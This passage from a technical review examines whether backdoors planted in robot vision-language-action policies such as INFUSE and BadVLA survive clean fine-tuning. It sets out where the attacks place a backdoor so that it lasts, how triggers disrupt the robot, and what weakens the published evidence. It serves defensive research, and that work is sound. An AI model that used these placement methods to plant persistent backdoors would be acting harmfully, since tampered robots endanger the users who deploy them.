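Another way to find out what fine-tuning changes is to test useful skills that the user's data does not exercise. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained π0 and GR00T N1.5 on the ten tasks of a LIBERO suite, one after another. It measures forgetting as the success rate on a task just after the policy learned it minus the success rate after later training, averaged over all the later stages and tasks.

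The title refers to training with replay, which mixes some examples from earlier tasks into each new task's data. The table gives the average drop in success on earlier tasks, in percentage points. The replay column is for training with 1,000 stored samples per task. A negative number means the policy improved.

| Policy and suite | New data only | New data, with a penalty on changing important weights | New data with replay |
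|---|---|---|---|
| π0, Object | 69.6 | 60.8 | −0.7 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 56.2 | 54.3 | −7.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, Object | 75.2 | 76.6 | 0.4 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-10 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 8.2 |

For the backdoor, fine-tuning on clean data matches the first column, because clean data contains no examples of the planted behaviour to replay. Forgetting is severe in that column. The paper's title describes a different experiment, so it isn't evidence that backdoors will last.

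The penalty in the middle column is relevant to the drift argument. It uses elastic weight consolidation, which estimates from Fisher information which weights mattered for earlier tasks and discourages changes to them. If keeping Fisher-weighted drift low were enough to preserve a behaviour, the penalty should have helped considerably, but it made little difference. This suggests that low drift is not enough, though a stronger penalty might have worked better.

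In the same experiments, the researchers also tested whether the backbone or the action head caused the forgetting. After training π0 on a new task, they combined its new backbone with the action head from the previous task, and then the new head with the old backbone. The new backbone caused the larger drop in success on the previous task in all four suites. They attribute this to changes in the backbone's representations, which no longer matched what the old head had learned. The backbone was therefore the main source of forgetting here, although it had the smallest parameter updates in Zhou and colleagues' measurements. The two findings concern different models and training recipes and do not contradict each other, but together they suggest that a small change in the weights may not mean a small change in behaviour.

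Much of what π0 had learned about a forgotten task was evidently still in its backbone, though, even when the robot could no longer use it. When π0 was trained on the old task again, starting from the backbone that had since been trained on later tasks, it regained its earlier peak in about 6 to 10 per cent of the original number of steps. A small policy without pretraining needed between 33 and 187 per cent. A backdoor might fade in the same way and leave a trace that a little further training could revive. That training would need to include the trigger or something close to it, since π0 recovered its skills by retraining on the original tasks with the full original data.

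A backdoor may fade more slowly or more quickly than a skill. LIBERO tasks share an arm and a way of moving, so learning one task can directly disturb another. Clean data that never shows the mug may disturb the response to it much less, so the backdoor could outlast the skills. But many varied pretraining demonstrations support a useful skill, while a planted response may depend on a few narrow features that a modest shift in the backbone would disrupt.

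### LoRA against full fine-tuning

The amount of forgetting also depends on how the model is trained. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied the earlier stage when developers first turn a vision-language model into a robot policy. They attribute the model's loss of general abilities to the mismatch between internet data and robot data. To reduce this mismatch, they described the robot's movements in ordinary language, which let them train with LoRA alone. They report that this averted catastrophic forgetting. Because they combined LoRA with the change in data, the result does not show how well LoRA would prevent forgetting on ordinary action data.

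LoRA's low rank does not in itself protect a backdoor. If an attacker's change to a weight matrix is the product of one column and one row, a rank-1 LoRA correction could cancel it exactly. However, clean data doesn't penalise the response to the trigger in either LoRA or full fine-tuning, so nothing in the training objective favours that correction. LoRA training isn't necessarily gentle, either. Hugging Face recommends a learning rate about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning, and a higher rank brings LoRA closer to full fine-tuning.

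Full fine-tuning overwrites the downloaded weights, whereas LoRA keeps them in a file separate from its correction until the user merges the two. If the user removes the correction or trains a new one for another task, the policy starts again from the original weights, including anything an attacker left in them.

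## Do backdoors survive clean fine-tuning on the same kind of robot?

Some backdoors do survive, at least in simulation. The strongest evidence comes from INFUSE, which Zhou and colleagues designed to outlast a user's training. They planted the backdoor while training a policy on LIBERO-90 and treated the result as the base policy an attacker would publish. They then fine-tuned it, as a user would, on clean demonstrations from four other suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10) and tested it on those suites with and without the trigger object in the scene. The user's tasks differ from the ones used for planting, but the simulated arm and its action format stay the same.

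### The LIBERO results

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues ran the same test on three other attacks: BadVLA, a BadNets-style attack with a fixed patch in the camera image, and an attack adapted from research on adversarial patches, which are images that confuse a policy nobody has tampered with. The table shows the results after clean fine-tuning, in per cent. Each cell gives the ASR, calculated with the *BadVLA* formula, followed in brackets by the success rates without and with the trigger.

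| Policy and attack | Spatial | Goal | Object | LIBERO-10 | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, clean | – (96.9, 96.2) | – (95.5, 95.5) | – (98.1, 96.6) | – (95.1, 93.2) | – |
| OpenVLA, INFUSE | 96.6 (95.6, 2.0) | 93.3 (94.0, 5.0) | 99.9 (98.0, 0.0) | 91.3 (92.2, 5.4) | 95.3 |
| OpenVLA, BadVLA | 41.8 (92.4, 54.0) | 22.9 (75.5, 67.8) | 36.3 (95.5, 60.6) | 25.9 (85.0, 66.4) | 31.7 |
| OpenVLA, adversarial | 26.1 (94.7, 70.5) | 19.0 (90.6, 76.4) | 35.4 (98.5, 62.5) | 28.9 (89.2, 64.5) | 27.4 |
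| OpenVLA, BadNets-style | 5.2 (92.5, 91.0) | 17.1 (91.5, 78.5) | 4.3 (97.2, 92.4) | 4.7 (90.5, 88.6) | 7.8 |
| π0.5, clean | – (98.8, 98.0) | – (98.0, 97.8) | – (98.2, 97.6) | – (92.0, 91.6) | – |
| π0.5, INFUSE | 73.5 (92.0, 20.6) | 82.8 (89.4, 9.0) | 94.1 (92.4, 0.0) | 93.1 (88.8, 3.2) | 85.9 |
| π0.5, BadVLA | 39.5 (91.6, 56.2) | 72.5 (89.8, 20.4) | 29.1 (90.6, 66.8) | 39.7 (82.0, 50.8) | 45.2 |

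On OpenVLA, the INFUSE result holds whichever score is used, because the policy succeeded in at most 5.4 per cent of runs with the trigger and at least 92 per cent without it.

The other attacks faded to different degrees. Zhou and colleagues describe earlier backdoors as "easily erased", which fits the BadNets-style attack well but is too strong for the BadVLA attack. Outside the Goal suite, the BadNets-style trigger lowered success by only 1.5 to 4.8 points, while the clean policy's success fell by up to 1.9 points under the same conditions. The BadVLA trigger still caused 38 additional failures per hundred runs on LIBERO-Spatial, and on π0.5 it cut success on the Goal suite from 89.8 to 20.4 per cent. The BadVLA attack also has a higher ASR than the adversarial one on OpenVLA, although their triggers do almost equal damage, with an average gap between untriggered and triggered success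 of 24.9 points for one and 24.8 for the other.

INFUSE was less reliable on π0.5. About a fifth of the triggered runs on LIBERO-Spatial still succeeded. The success rates for π0.5 are all multiples of 0.2 per cent, which suggests 500 runs per suite. With that many runs, chance variation between them can't explain the difference between 73.5 per cent on Spatial and 94.1 per cent on Object. The difference may come from the suites themselves or from the particular fine-tuning run, and a single set of figures per suite isn't enough to separate the two.

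The attack also lowered π0.5's average success rate without the trigger to 90.7 per cent, against 96.8 for the clean policy, so the backdoored policy failed nearly three times as often. On OpenVLA, success fell by only 1.4 points. Zhou and colleagues call the clean success rates stable on both models, which is generous for π0.5. Still, a user who had never fine-tuned a clean copy of the same base model would have no baseline for comparison.

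The paper's abstract gives a mean ASR of 91.0 per cent in simulation, which is neither of the LIBERO averages. It is the mean of three model averages, the third being SpatialVLA's in SimplerEnv:

(95.3 + 85.9 + 91.7) / 3 = 91.0.

The same calculation for the BadVLA attack gives (31.7 + 45.2 + 39.4) / 3 = 38.8. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues report that INFUSE scores 95.3 per cent on LIBERO, but that figure leaves out π0.5. The LIBERO average is 90.6 per cent when both models are included.

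### Why the location of the backdoor matters

INFUSE changes only the parts of the model that users' training tends to leave unchanged. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept the action head and the state projector fixed and planted the backdoor in the two backbones and the projector between them, the parts that had changed least in their drift measurements.

To check that this made the difference, they repeated the experiment on OpenVLA, planting the backdoor once in the whole model and once only in the sensitive parts. These are the averages over the four suites after clean fine-tuning, with scores in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

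| Parts changed during planting | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | Gap | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable parts only (INFUSE) | 95.0 | 3.1 | 91.9 | 95.3 |
| Whole model | 92.2 | 53.3 | 38.9 | 42.2 |
| Sensitive parts only | 85.3 | 82.9 | 2.4 | 10.8 |
| None (clean policy) | 96.4 | 95.4 | 1.0 | – |

The backdoor in the sensitive parts was essentially gone, since its trigger lowered success by 2.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the clean policy. The 10.8 per cent attack success rate mostly reflects general damage to the policy.

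The whole-model result is more surprising. The stable parts, which make up nearly all of OpenVLA's weights, could change in both experiments. Planting the backdoor in the whole model only meant that the action head and the state projector could change too. Yet this more than halved how much of the backdoor survived, with ASRs ranging from 25.7 per cent on LIBERO-10 to 61.1 per cent on Goal.

One interpretation, which Zhou and colleagues did not test, is that an action head left trainable during planting absorbs much of the planted behaviour, and the user's fine-tuning then overwrites it. Suppose a blue mug in the picture slightly changes the backbone's output. A trainable head can learn to turn that slight change into a large wrong movement, so training puts little pressure on the backbone to respond more strongly. The user's fine-tuning then retrains the head on scenes without the mug, and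 the slight change may lose its effect. If the head is fixed during planting, the backbone has to change its output enough for the existing head to produce a wrong movement. That large change can remain after the user retrains the head, and the retrained head has not been trained on it.

Two of the paper's illustrations are consistent with this. Maps of the policy's attention (how strongly each part of the image feeds into its computation) show that policies backdoored with INFUSE still focus on the trigger after fine-tuning, while those backdoored with the comparison attacks lose that focus. The path of the robot's hand is also partly corrected, as one would expect if the backbone still responded to the trigger but the head used that response differently. But these are selected examples, and strong attention to a mug does not establish that the mug causes the failure.

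Another possible explanation is that the whole-model backdoor was weaker to begin with. The published ablation scores can't rule this out because they were all measured after the user's fine-tuning. An experiment like the one on forgetting in π0 could decide between the two explanations. It would give the fine-tuned whole-model policy back the action head it had before that fine-tuning, then test it with and without the trigger. If the policy again failed almost completely with the trigger but performed well without it, that would suggest that the head had carried much of the backdoor.

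If the interpretation is right, users who train only the action part of a policy, which is the default for SmolVLA and GR00T, should expect a backdoor like INFUSE to last at least as well as it did in these experiments. Zhou and colleagues tested neither model.

The success rates also show only how often the robot failed, not whether the policy still produced the attacker's chosen action, and the path of the hand suggests that the movement had changed. So the experiment is good evidence that a trigger can still disrupt a robot's work, but much weaker evidence that the attacker still controls what the robot does.

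### Was the fine-tuning really arbitrary?

Zhou and colleagues claim that INFUSE remains effective "even with arbitrary user fine-tuning", and repeat the claim on their project page. Their experiments cover a much narrower range of fine-tuning.

The attacker in their scenario cannot see the user's data. But they tested the backdoor's survival on the same four suites they had used to find which parts of the policy stay stable, so the attacker in effect knew in advance which tasks the user would choose.

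This overlap probably helped INFUSE only a little. The difference between the stable and the sensitive parts was so large that fine-tuning on almost any one of the suites would probably have produced the same division. But an attacker who has to guess how a stranger will train the policy faces a harder problem than the one in this experiment. Measuring stability on two suites and survival on the other two would have been a fairer test. (The SpatialVLA experiment does use a dataset that was not among those for the stability measurements.)

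The training method may matter more than the choice of tasks. A part that was "stable" under one way of fine-tuning might move further under another, such as one that uses a higher learning rate, or one that trains the vision encoder in full but restricts the language model to LoRA, as one of openpi's configurations does. The drift figures in the paper's main text are only for OpenVLA-OFT, so they don't show whether the same division holds for π0.5, which has a different action part and takes the robot's state as text.

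Neither the main text nor the project page gives the number of fine-tuning steps or the learning rate for the LIBERO tests. The project page listed the code as "Coming Soon" in February 2026. Each combination of model and suite has only one set of results, with no indication of how much they would vary if another user repeated the training.

Zhou and colleagues plot scores from before and after fine-tuning, and the comparison attacks' scores drop sharply. This suggests that the fine-tuning was not trivially short. If it was enough to remove most of a BadNets-style backdoor, INFUSE's survival is some evidence that it resists fine-tuning. The earlier scores appear only in a chart, so readers can't calculate precisely how much of its score INFUSE retained.

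### How backdoors fade over a training run

Other researchers have reported the attack's score after a stated number of clean training steps, which is missing here. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* reports this for a targeted backdoor in OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test on π0, using LoRA and two suites. *FlowHijack*'s score is the share of triggered runs that fail for any reason. The table gives the scores in per cent, with retention in brackets.

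| Clean fine-tuning steps | Targeted backdoor, OpenVLA-OFT, Spatial (TSR) | FlowHijack, π0, Goal (failure rate) | FlowHijack, π0, Spatial (failure rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.4 | 100 | 73.3 |
| 1,000 | 77.4 (89.6) | 100 (100) | 72.8 (99.3) |
| 3,000 | – | 86.7 (86.7) | 64.7 (88.3) |
| 5,000 | 73.4 (85.0) | 69.8 (69.8) | 58.2 (79.4) |
| 10,000 | – | 67.7 (67.7) | 55.6 (75.9) |

The targeted attack counted as a success only if the robot completed the attacker's whole task. After 5,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, the robot still did so in 73.4 per cent of 500 triggered runs.

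The decline is harder to interpret than it looks, because the policy was also getting worse at the user's tasks. Success without the trigger fell from 95.2 to 94.6 per cent after 1,000 steps and to 90.2 after 5,000. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* notes that part of the lower TSR therefore probably reflects poorer handling of objects in general. A rough correction assumes that the attacker's task suffered in the same proportion as the user's:

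- After 1,000 steps, general decline alone would give 86.4 × 94.6/95.2 = 85.9 per cent. The observed TSR is 8.5 points lower.
- After 5,000 steps, it would give 86.4 × 90.2/95.2 = 81.9 per cent. The observed TSR is again 8.5 points lower.

On this estimate, clean training weakened the backdoor itself in the first 1,000 steps and did nothing more to it in the next 4,000. The exact match between the estimates at 1,000 and 5,000 steps is partly luck. If the runs are independent, chance alone could explain the drop in TSR from 77.4 to 73.4 per cent, but not the earlier drop from 86.4 to 77.4. A useful comparison would be a policy without a backdoor given the same training, because more training on clean demonstrations should not normally make a policy worse at the demonstrated tasks.

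The persistence test also leaves out how often the triggered robot failed the user's task. In runs where the robot no longer reached the attacker's goal, it may have completed the user's task or failed in a different way.

π0 shows a different pattern. FlowHijack's score barely moved in the first 1,000 steps, fell substantially by 5,000 and then almost levelled off. Success without the trigger rose slightly over the same period, from 94.0 to 94.7 per cent on Goal and from 95.8 to 96.1 on Spatial, so general damage can't account for the decline. Nor would a user have noticed anything unusual in ordinary runs.

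Clean fine-tuning removed about a third of the trigger's effect on the Goal suite and a quarter on the Spatial suite. The gap between untriggered and triggered success shrank from 94.0 to 62.4 points on Goal over 10,000 steps, and from 69.1 to 51.7 on Spatial.

The levelling off could mean that clean training cannot remove part of the backdoor. An and colleagues suggest that it occupies a small set of directions in the weights that ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes, but they do not measure this. A learning rate that declined over the run would also flatten the curve, and chance might too. Most of the attack scores in their main comparison are multiples of 1/45, which suggests about 45 triggered runs per suite. If the fine-tuning test used a similar number, a failure rate of 67.7 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 53 to 80 per cent. The overall decline on Goal is too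 large to be noise, but the data cannot show whether it had stopped.

Longer training might therefore have removed more. An and colleagues trained their own models for 30,000 steps, three times as long as the longest clean run in the test. Step counts are also a poor way to compare training across studies, because the number of examples per step and the size of the weight changes can differ.

### Recovery and adaptation

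INFUSE survived better than either of these backdoors, even though its test seems harder. To test INFUSE, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on a different suite from the one used to plant the backdoor. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* describes its test as recovery training, in which a policy that had already learned LIBERO-Spatial and the backdoor received further training on clean LIBERO-Spatial data. An and colleagues say only that they used "the clean dataset", which presumably means the suite the policy had already been trained on.

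Recovery training tends to change the weights less than training on new tasks does, because a policy that already imitates the demonstrations well has a small loss and usually small gradients, which produce small updates. A user with new tasks starts with larger errors, and correcting them is likely to disturb the response to the trigger more. Retention of 85 per cent after recovery training is therefore not a reliable forecast for users who adapt the policy to other work. However, recovery data shows the same scenes in which the attacker planted the backdoor, only without the trigger, so the changes that recovery training does make are more likely to affect the triggered response as well.

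The placement of the backdoor might explain why FlowHijack faded and INFUSE did not. An and colleagues let both the backbone and the action part of π0 change while planting the backdoor, which is closer to the whole-model version in Zhou and colleagues' ablation than to INFUSE. Under the interpretation above, such a backdoor would partly fade. But the two attacks also differ in the model, the trigger and the user's training, so this comparison can't show whether placement made the difference.

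Papers on attacks during the user's own fine-tuning may not test whether the backdoor survives later clean training. Guo and colleagues, whose trigger is the arm's starting position, tried to remove their backdoor by pruning neurons and compressing images, and to prevent it with a training-time defence called Semantic Shield. They did not fine-tune the finished policy on clean data. That test would be informative because in many policies the joint readings enter through a small state layer. In OpenVLA-OFT, that layer was among the parts that changed most during clean fine-tuning, so a backdoor that depends on it may fade faster than one triggered by an object in view.

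## Why do two studies disagree about the same backdoor?

*BadVLA* reports that its backdoor survives further fine-tuning on other LIBERO suites, with a mean ASR between 90.6 and 97.9 per cent. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 conference version also says the attack withstands fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues measured an ASR of 31.7 per cent for the same attack on OpenVLA after clean fine-tuning. Both groups used the same ASR formula and the same simulated test bed, so the disagreement must come from the policies or from how the researchers trained them.

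### A backdoor with no wrong action in it

BadVLA never shows the policy a wrong movement during training, unlike many backdoor attacks, which pair the trigger with one. In OpenVLA, it alters the projector so that adding the trigger to a camera image greatly changes the numbers the projector outputs. The output for images without the trigger is meant to stay much the same. *BadVLA* measures the trigger's effect by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between the outputs for an image with and without the trigger fell from 0.98 to 0.21.

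In a second stage, the attacker freezes the projector and trains the rest of the network on clean demonstrations alone, so the later layers learn to act only on the projector's ordinary outputs. When a mug serving as the trigger appears on the counter, those layers receive displaced outputs unlike anything in their training, and the arm moves incorrectly. It typically starts the task normally, then drifts further off course as the errors add up.

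The attack's second stage is clean fine-tuning, much like a user's, and lasted 30,000 steps for OpenVLA. When this stage was skipped, the policy failed every task with or without the trigger. When it was included, the policy averaged 95.9 per cent success without the trigger but still failed completely with it. A user who freezes the projector and trains everything else on clean data is therefore continuing the attack's second stage.

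### What the re-fine-tuning table contains

The survival test, mentioned earlier, moved each backdoored policy from one LIBERO suite to the others, where every policy started with no successes. The table shows the results after further fine-tuning. Each cell gives the success rate without the trigger, then the ASR, both in per cent.

| Backdoor planted on | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Object | Spatial | Published mean ASR | Mean ASR on new suites |
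|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | – | 70.0, 71.2 | 98.3, 100 | 86.7, 91.3 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| Goal | 81.7, 86.0 | – | 96.7, 98.4 | 100, 100 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Object | 93.3, 98.2 | 93.3, 94.9 | – | 95.0, 100 | 97.9 | 97.7 |
| Spatial | 78.3, 82.4 | 95.0, 96.6 | 100, 100 | – | 94.8 | 93.0 |

The published means include a fourth score, for the suite on which the researchers planted the backdoor. These scores are identical to the last decimal before and after the further training, so they were probably copied from the earlier results rather than measured again. Either way, they don't measure whether the backdoor survives on new tasks. The last column excludes them, which lowers the means by 0.2 to 3.1 points.

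*BadVLA* does not report the triggered success rates for this test, but they can be worked out from the ASR formula. For the policy moved from LIBERO-10 to Goal, success without the trigger was 70.0 per cent, against 98.3 for the clean policy. That ratio, 0.712, accounts for the full ASR of 71.2 per cent, so triggered success must have been zero. The same holds in all twelve cells, except that in two of them the cap at 100 per cent could hide one or two successful triggered runs. The lower ASRs therefore reflect policies that had not fully learned the new suite, rather than a less destructive trigger.

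The two studies therefore disagree more sharply than the ASRs suggest. In the *BadVLA* test, average success on new suites was 90.7 per cent without the trigger and essentially zero with it. In Zhou and colleagues' test of the same attack on OpenVLA, it was 87.1 per cent without the trigger and 62.2 per cent with it. Chance can't explain the difference. The success rates in the re-fine-tuning table are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 runs per suite. With zero successes in 60 runs, the true rate is likely to be below about 6 per cent.

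(The table does have slips. It gives a mean ASR of 50.0 for one policy before re-fine-tuning, although a score of 100 and three zeros average 25. The accompanying text also attributes the 98.2 to a move from LIBERO-10 to Object, when it belongs to the reverse move.)

### Did the projector stay frozen?

The simplest explanation is that *BadVLA* reused its second stage for the re-fine-tuning, with the projector frozen, while Zhou and colleagues' simulated user trained the projector. *BadVLA* does not state which weights the re-fine-tuning changed. Its re-fine-tuning results resemble those of the second stage, with success on ordinary runs rising from zero to about 90 per cent and success on triggered runs staying at zero. But a backdoor that survived training of the whole network would produce the same figures.

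If the projector is frozen and the vision encoder before it doesn't change either, a given triggered image produces exactly the same projector output after fine-tuning as before, so the displacement cannot fade. The backdoor can then fail only if the later layers happen to learn to handle that output correctly, and clean data contains no examples of it.

If the projector is trainable, the outcome depends on how much the trigger resembles the user's scenes. Treat the projector as a single matrix W, and let d be the change that the trigger makes to its input. The displacement is then Wd. A training step on clean inputs vᵢ changes the matrix by

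ΔW = −η Σᵢ δᵢvᵢᵀ,

where η is the learning rate and δᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the projector's output for vᵢ. The displacement changes by

ΔWd = −η Σᵢ δᵢ(vᵢ·d).

If d is at right angles to everything in the clean scenes, each product vᵢ·d is zero and training the projector leaves the displacement unchanged. If the trigger shares features with objects in the user's scenes, the products are larger and training can either shrink or enlarge the displacement. OpenVLA's actual projector has more than one layer, and a user may also train the vision encoder, which changes d itself. So the backdoor can fade when the projector is unfrozen, but it may not.

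Zhou and colleagues object that BadVLA assumes an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning. That assumption fits the outside training service described in *BadVLA*, which could keep the projector frozen, but not a user who downloads a policy and fine-tunes it themselves. Even then, the software's default settings may freeze the vision side.

### Other differences between the two tests

**Trigger.** *BadVLA* tested three triggers: a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. In its re-fine-tuning table, the success rates on the suite where the backdoor was planted match those for the pixel block and not those for either object, so the survival test almost certainly used the block. Zhou and colleagues, however, say that BadVLA, like their own attack, uses three-dimensional objects as triggers. Little else in a LIBERO kitchen looks like a uniform block, but a mug resembles other crockery,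 and one LIBERO-10 task involves placing a mug. By the argument above, training on such scenes is more likely to disturb the response to a mug than to a block. Before any further training the difference was negligible, with mean ASRs of 98.3 per cent for the block and 97.8 per cent for the mug. *BadVLA* reports no re-fine-tuning results for the mug, so we don't know whether a gap opens later.

The two studies started from different checkpoints, but this probably doesn't explain why they disagree. Each OpenVLA policy in *BadVLA* had learned a single suite of at most ten tasks before the attack, whereas Zhou and colleagues planted their backdoors during training on the 90 tasks of LIBERO-90. Later layers trained on 90 tasks have processed a wider range of projector outputs, and may be better at handling a strange one. But this would weaken the backdoor from the start, and Zhou and colleagues'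 chart shows BadVLA's score falling sharply during the user's fine-tuning, so the backdoor must have worked fairly well before then. The *BadVLA* policies' starting point should also have made survival harder, because a policy that fails every run on a new suite has a lot to learn, and large errors usually mean large changes to the weights.

**Length and rank of training.** A very short re-fine-tuning would leave most backdoors intact. The number of steps is unpublished, but it was evidently enough to raise the policies' average success rate from zero to 90.7 per cent. LoRA may have limited the changes, since the second stage used it with rank 8 and the re-fine-tuning may have used the same setting. If Zhou and colleagues' user trained all the weights, training could change the model more freely. Low rank does not reliably protect a backdoor, though, since FlowHijack faded considerably under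 LoRA.

The two studies may disagree because Zhou and colleagues' copy of BadVLA was not faithful to the original. They had to adapt the attack to LIBERO-90, which the BadVLA paper had not done, and their main text describes the copy in two sentences without giving any settings. The copy may have displaced the triggered images less than the original did. Without the trigger, their BadVLA policy has a success rate of only 75.5 per cent on Goal, which could be a sign of a poor copy, but the original also scored low on Goal, at 70.0 per cent after planting on LIBERO-10.

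### Why location cannot be the whole story

Zhou and colleagues explain a backdoor's survival by its location in the model, but their own results for BadVLA are hard to explain that way. BadVLA displaces triggered images by changing only the projector in OpenVLA, and both the projector and the vision encoder in SpatialVLA. Zhou and colleagues list both modules as stable, so if location alone decided survival, BadVLA should last about as well as INFUSE. In their tests, it did much worse.

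The studies may disagree because the planted changes differed in size. Zhou and colleagues compare how far fine-tuning moves each module with how far it moves the others. To judge whether a backdoor will survive, it is more useful to compare how far fine-tuning moves a module with how far the attacker had moved it. A projector that barely changes during fine-tuning can still lose a backdoor if the attacker's change was equally small.

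The two backdoors also work differently. INFUSE trains the backbone to produce a wrong movement when the trigger is present, so the later layers receive a signal for a specific movement. BadVLA relies on the later layers not having learned to handle the shifted features that the projector produces for a triggered image. A user who trains those layers on new scenes may accidentally make them more robust to such features, even if the projector doesn't change. Because BadVLA trains its later layers only on clean data, the explanation suggested earlier for INFUSE's whole-model version, that the action head learns the planted response during the attack, cannot apply to BadVLA in the same way.

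Zhou and colleagues' results for BadVLA also vary widely between models. On the Goal suite after clean fine-tuning, the trigger lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 7.7 points and π0.5's by 69.4. This variation within one study makes it less surprising that another group, using a different trigger and perhaps freezing different weights, got a different result.

### Reruns by other groups

Fu and colleagues are the second independent group, after Li and colleagues, to confirm that BadVLA works on a policy that receives no further training. They ran 2,000 triggered episodes with OpenVLA, 500 on each suite, and none succeeded. Without the trigger, success was between 94.0 and 98.6 per cent. With π0.5, triggered success was at most 0.6 per cent on any suite. These results make it unlikely that the original scores were a fluke, but neither group went on to fine-tune a BadVLA policy on clean data,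 although Fu and colleagues did so with INFUSE.

In their closest test for BadVLA, Fu and colleagues ranked OpenVLA's modules by how far they had moved from the clean base checkpoint, then reset the weights of the top fifth to their original values. Triggered success stayed at zero on three suites and rose to 0.4 per cent on LIBERO-10. The same procedure restored triggered success to 77.2 per cent on Spatial for a policy with INFUSE, the backdoor that had lasted far better in Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. Much of what BadVLA depends on evidently lies outside the modules that change most. But this test resets a few modules completely, whereas fine-tuning changes all of them slightly over thousands of steps, so it cannot settle whether BadVLA survives a user's training.

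### An experiment that would settle it

The two tests differ in too many ways for their published results to show why they disagree. A direct experiment would start from one BadVLA checkpoint with one trigger and fine-tune copies of it on the same clean demonstrations from a new suite. The vision encoder would stay frozen in every copy, and the projector would be trained in only half of them. Each run would save the policy after, say, 1,000, 5,000, 15,000 and 30,000 steps. The learning rate would stay constant, so that any levelling-off in the results could not come from the learning-rate schedule. A clean policy would go through the same training for comparison, and each run would be repeated a few times to show how much the outcome varies.

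If triggered success stayed near zero with the projector frozen and rose towards 60 per cent with it trained, the frozen projector would explain the disagreement. By the sample-size formula used earlier, about eight runs per condition would be enough to detect a difference that large. If the backdoor survived in both conditions, the next step would be to repeat the experiment with a mug in place of the pixel block, and then with a checkpoint trained on LIBERO-90.

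The experiment should also record the cosine similarity between triggered and untriggered projector outputs at every checkpoint. If the robot recovered and the similarity had risen back towards 0.98, the user's training would have undone the displacement. If the robot recovered but the similarity stayed near 0.21, the projector would still be separating triggered images, and the later layers would have learned to handle them.

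## Does a backdoor survive a change of robot, task or action format?

The LIBERO experiments kept the same simulated arm and action format, but many users also change the cameras, the arm or the layers that output actions. There is some evidence on new scenes, tasks and arms, although few experiments isolate the effect of any one change. No one seems to have directly tested a new action format on a VLA, so any conclusion relies on reasoning and on experiments with other kinds of network.

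### New scenes and cameras

Zhou and colleagues tried INFUSE on a real seven-joint Franka arm with one external camera. After clean fine-tuning, they tested the backdoored OpenVLA-OFT policy on three tabletop tasks. Each cell gives the ASR, followed in brackets by the success rates without and with the trigger, all in per cent.

| Task | Clean policy | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock an object over | – (46, 45) | 27.0 (43, 32) | 78.6 (44, 8) |
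| Cover an object with a towel | – (24, 24) | 25.0 (24, 18) | 71.9 (23, 6) |
| Pick an object into a box | – (18, 18) | 57.7 (17, 7) | 88.9 (18, 2) |
| Average | – (29.3, 29.0) | 36.6 (28.0, 19.0) | 79.8 (28.3, 5.3) |

Because clean success was low, a high ASR again overstates the trigger's effect. INFUSE's ASR was highest on the box task, where the trigger caused only 16 additional failures per hundred runs, compared with 36 on the knocking task.

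The paper's main text does not give the number of runs, but every rate for a single task is a whole per cent, which is consistent with 100 runs per condition. If so, chance can't explain the INFUSE results on any of the three tasks, and it is unlikely to explain the combined BadVLA results, where successes fell from 84 in 300 runs to 57 in 300. The BadVLA backdoor had weakened a great deal but had probably not disappeared.

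This test changes the robot's surroundings more than the robot itself. LIBERO also simulates a Franka arm, and Zhou and colleagues describe the result as a transfer from simulation to reality, so they presumably planted the backdoor in simulation. The policy then had to work with real images, lighting and objects, but the arm and the form of its commands stayed much the same.

A new camera can also change where the trigger appears in the image. *TabVLA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reported that its targeted backdoor tolerated changes to the trigger's design and weakened only when the trigger was in a different position from the one used to plant the backdoor. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the same paper, gives the figures. The attack makes OpenVLA open its gripper mid-task, as in the third attack illustrated in *TMT*. A run counts as a successful attack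 if the gripper opens within 0.05 seconds of the trigger appearing.

The trigger was a coloured shape that always appeared in the same corner of the image when the backdoor was planted. Changing its shape, size or opacity left the ASR at 99.5 per cent. The trigger still worked in 85.5 per cent of runs when moved to the opposite corner, but in only 0.5 per cent when moved to the centre. Distance from the original corner alone can't explain this, since the opposite corner is further away than the centre.

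Xu and colleagues tested their attack on a real Franka arm, using a cube that stayed in one place on the table as the trigger. The camera's view changed as the arm moved, so the cube drifted across the image. The attack succeeded in 20 per cent of 200 trials, and they attribute this low rate to the drift. They had also switched to a different policy, π0-FAST, and replaced a drawn shape with a solid object, so the drift may not be the only cause.

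These policies received no further clean training, so the experiments don't measure persistence, but they do show how a persistence test could mislead. If a user moves the camera and the trigger stops working, the backdoor may still be in the weights and may work again when the object returns to its old place in the image. INFUSE kept much of its effect under a real camera, so not every backdoor is this sensitive to the trigger's position in the image, but Zhou and colleagues do not report in the main text how far that position had changed.

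### New tasks

A change of task alone seems to do little harm to a backdoor with a visual trigger. The INFUSE backdoor survived clean fine-tuning on LIBERO suites other than the one used to plant it. In a simpler test, Xu and colleagues backdoored a policy while training it on the Spatial suite, then ran it on the Goal suite without further fine-tuning. The policy lifted an object in 134 of 200 runs, and the trigger opened the gripper in 96.3 per cent of those.

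Their text-only backdoor, triggered by wording in the instruction, worked in 1 of 138 such runs. The policy had learned to respond to the trigger only as part of the Spatial suite's instructions, and new tasks come with new instructions, which would explain the failure. But the text-only backdoors in this study also varied widely between training runs, even on the original suite, so a single policy is weak evidence about text triggers in general.

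### A new arm

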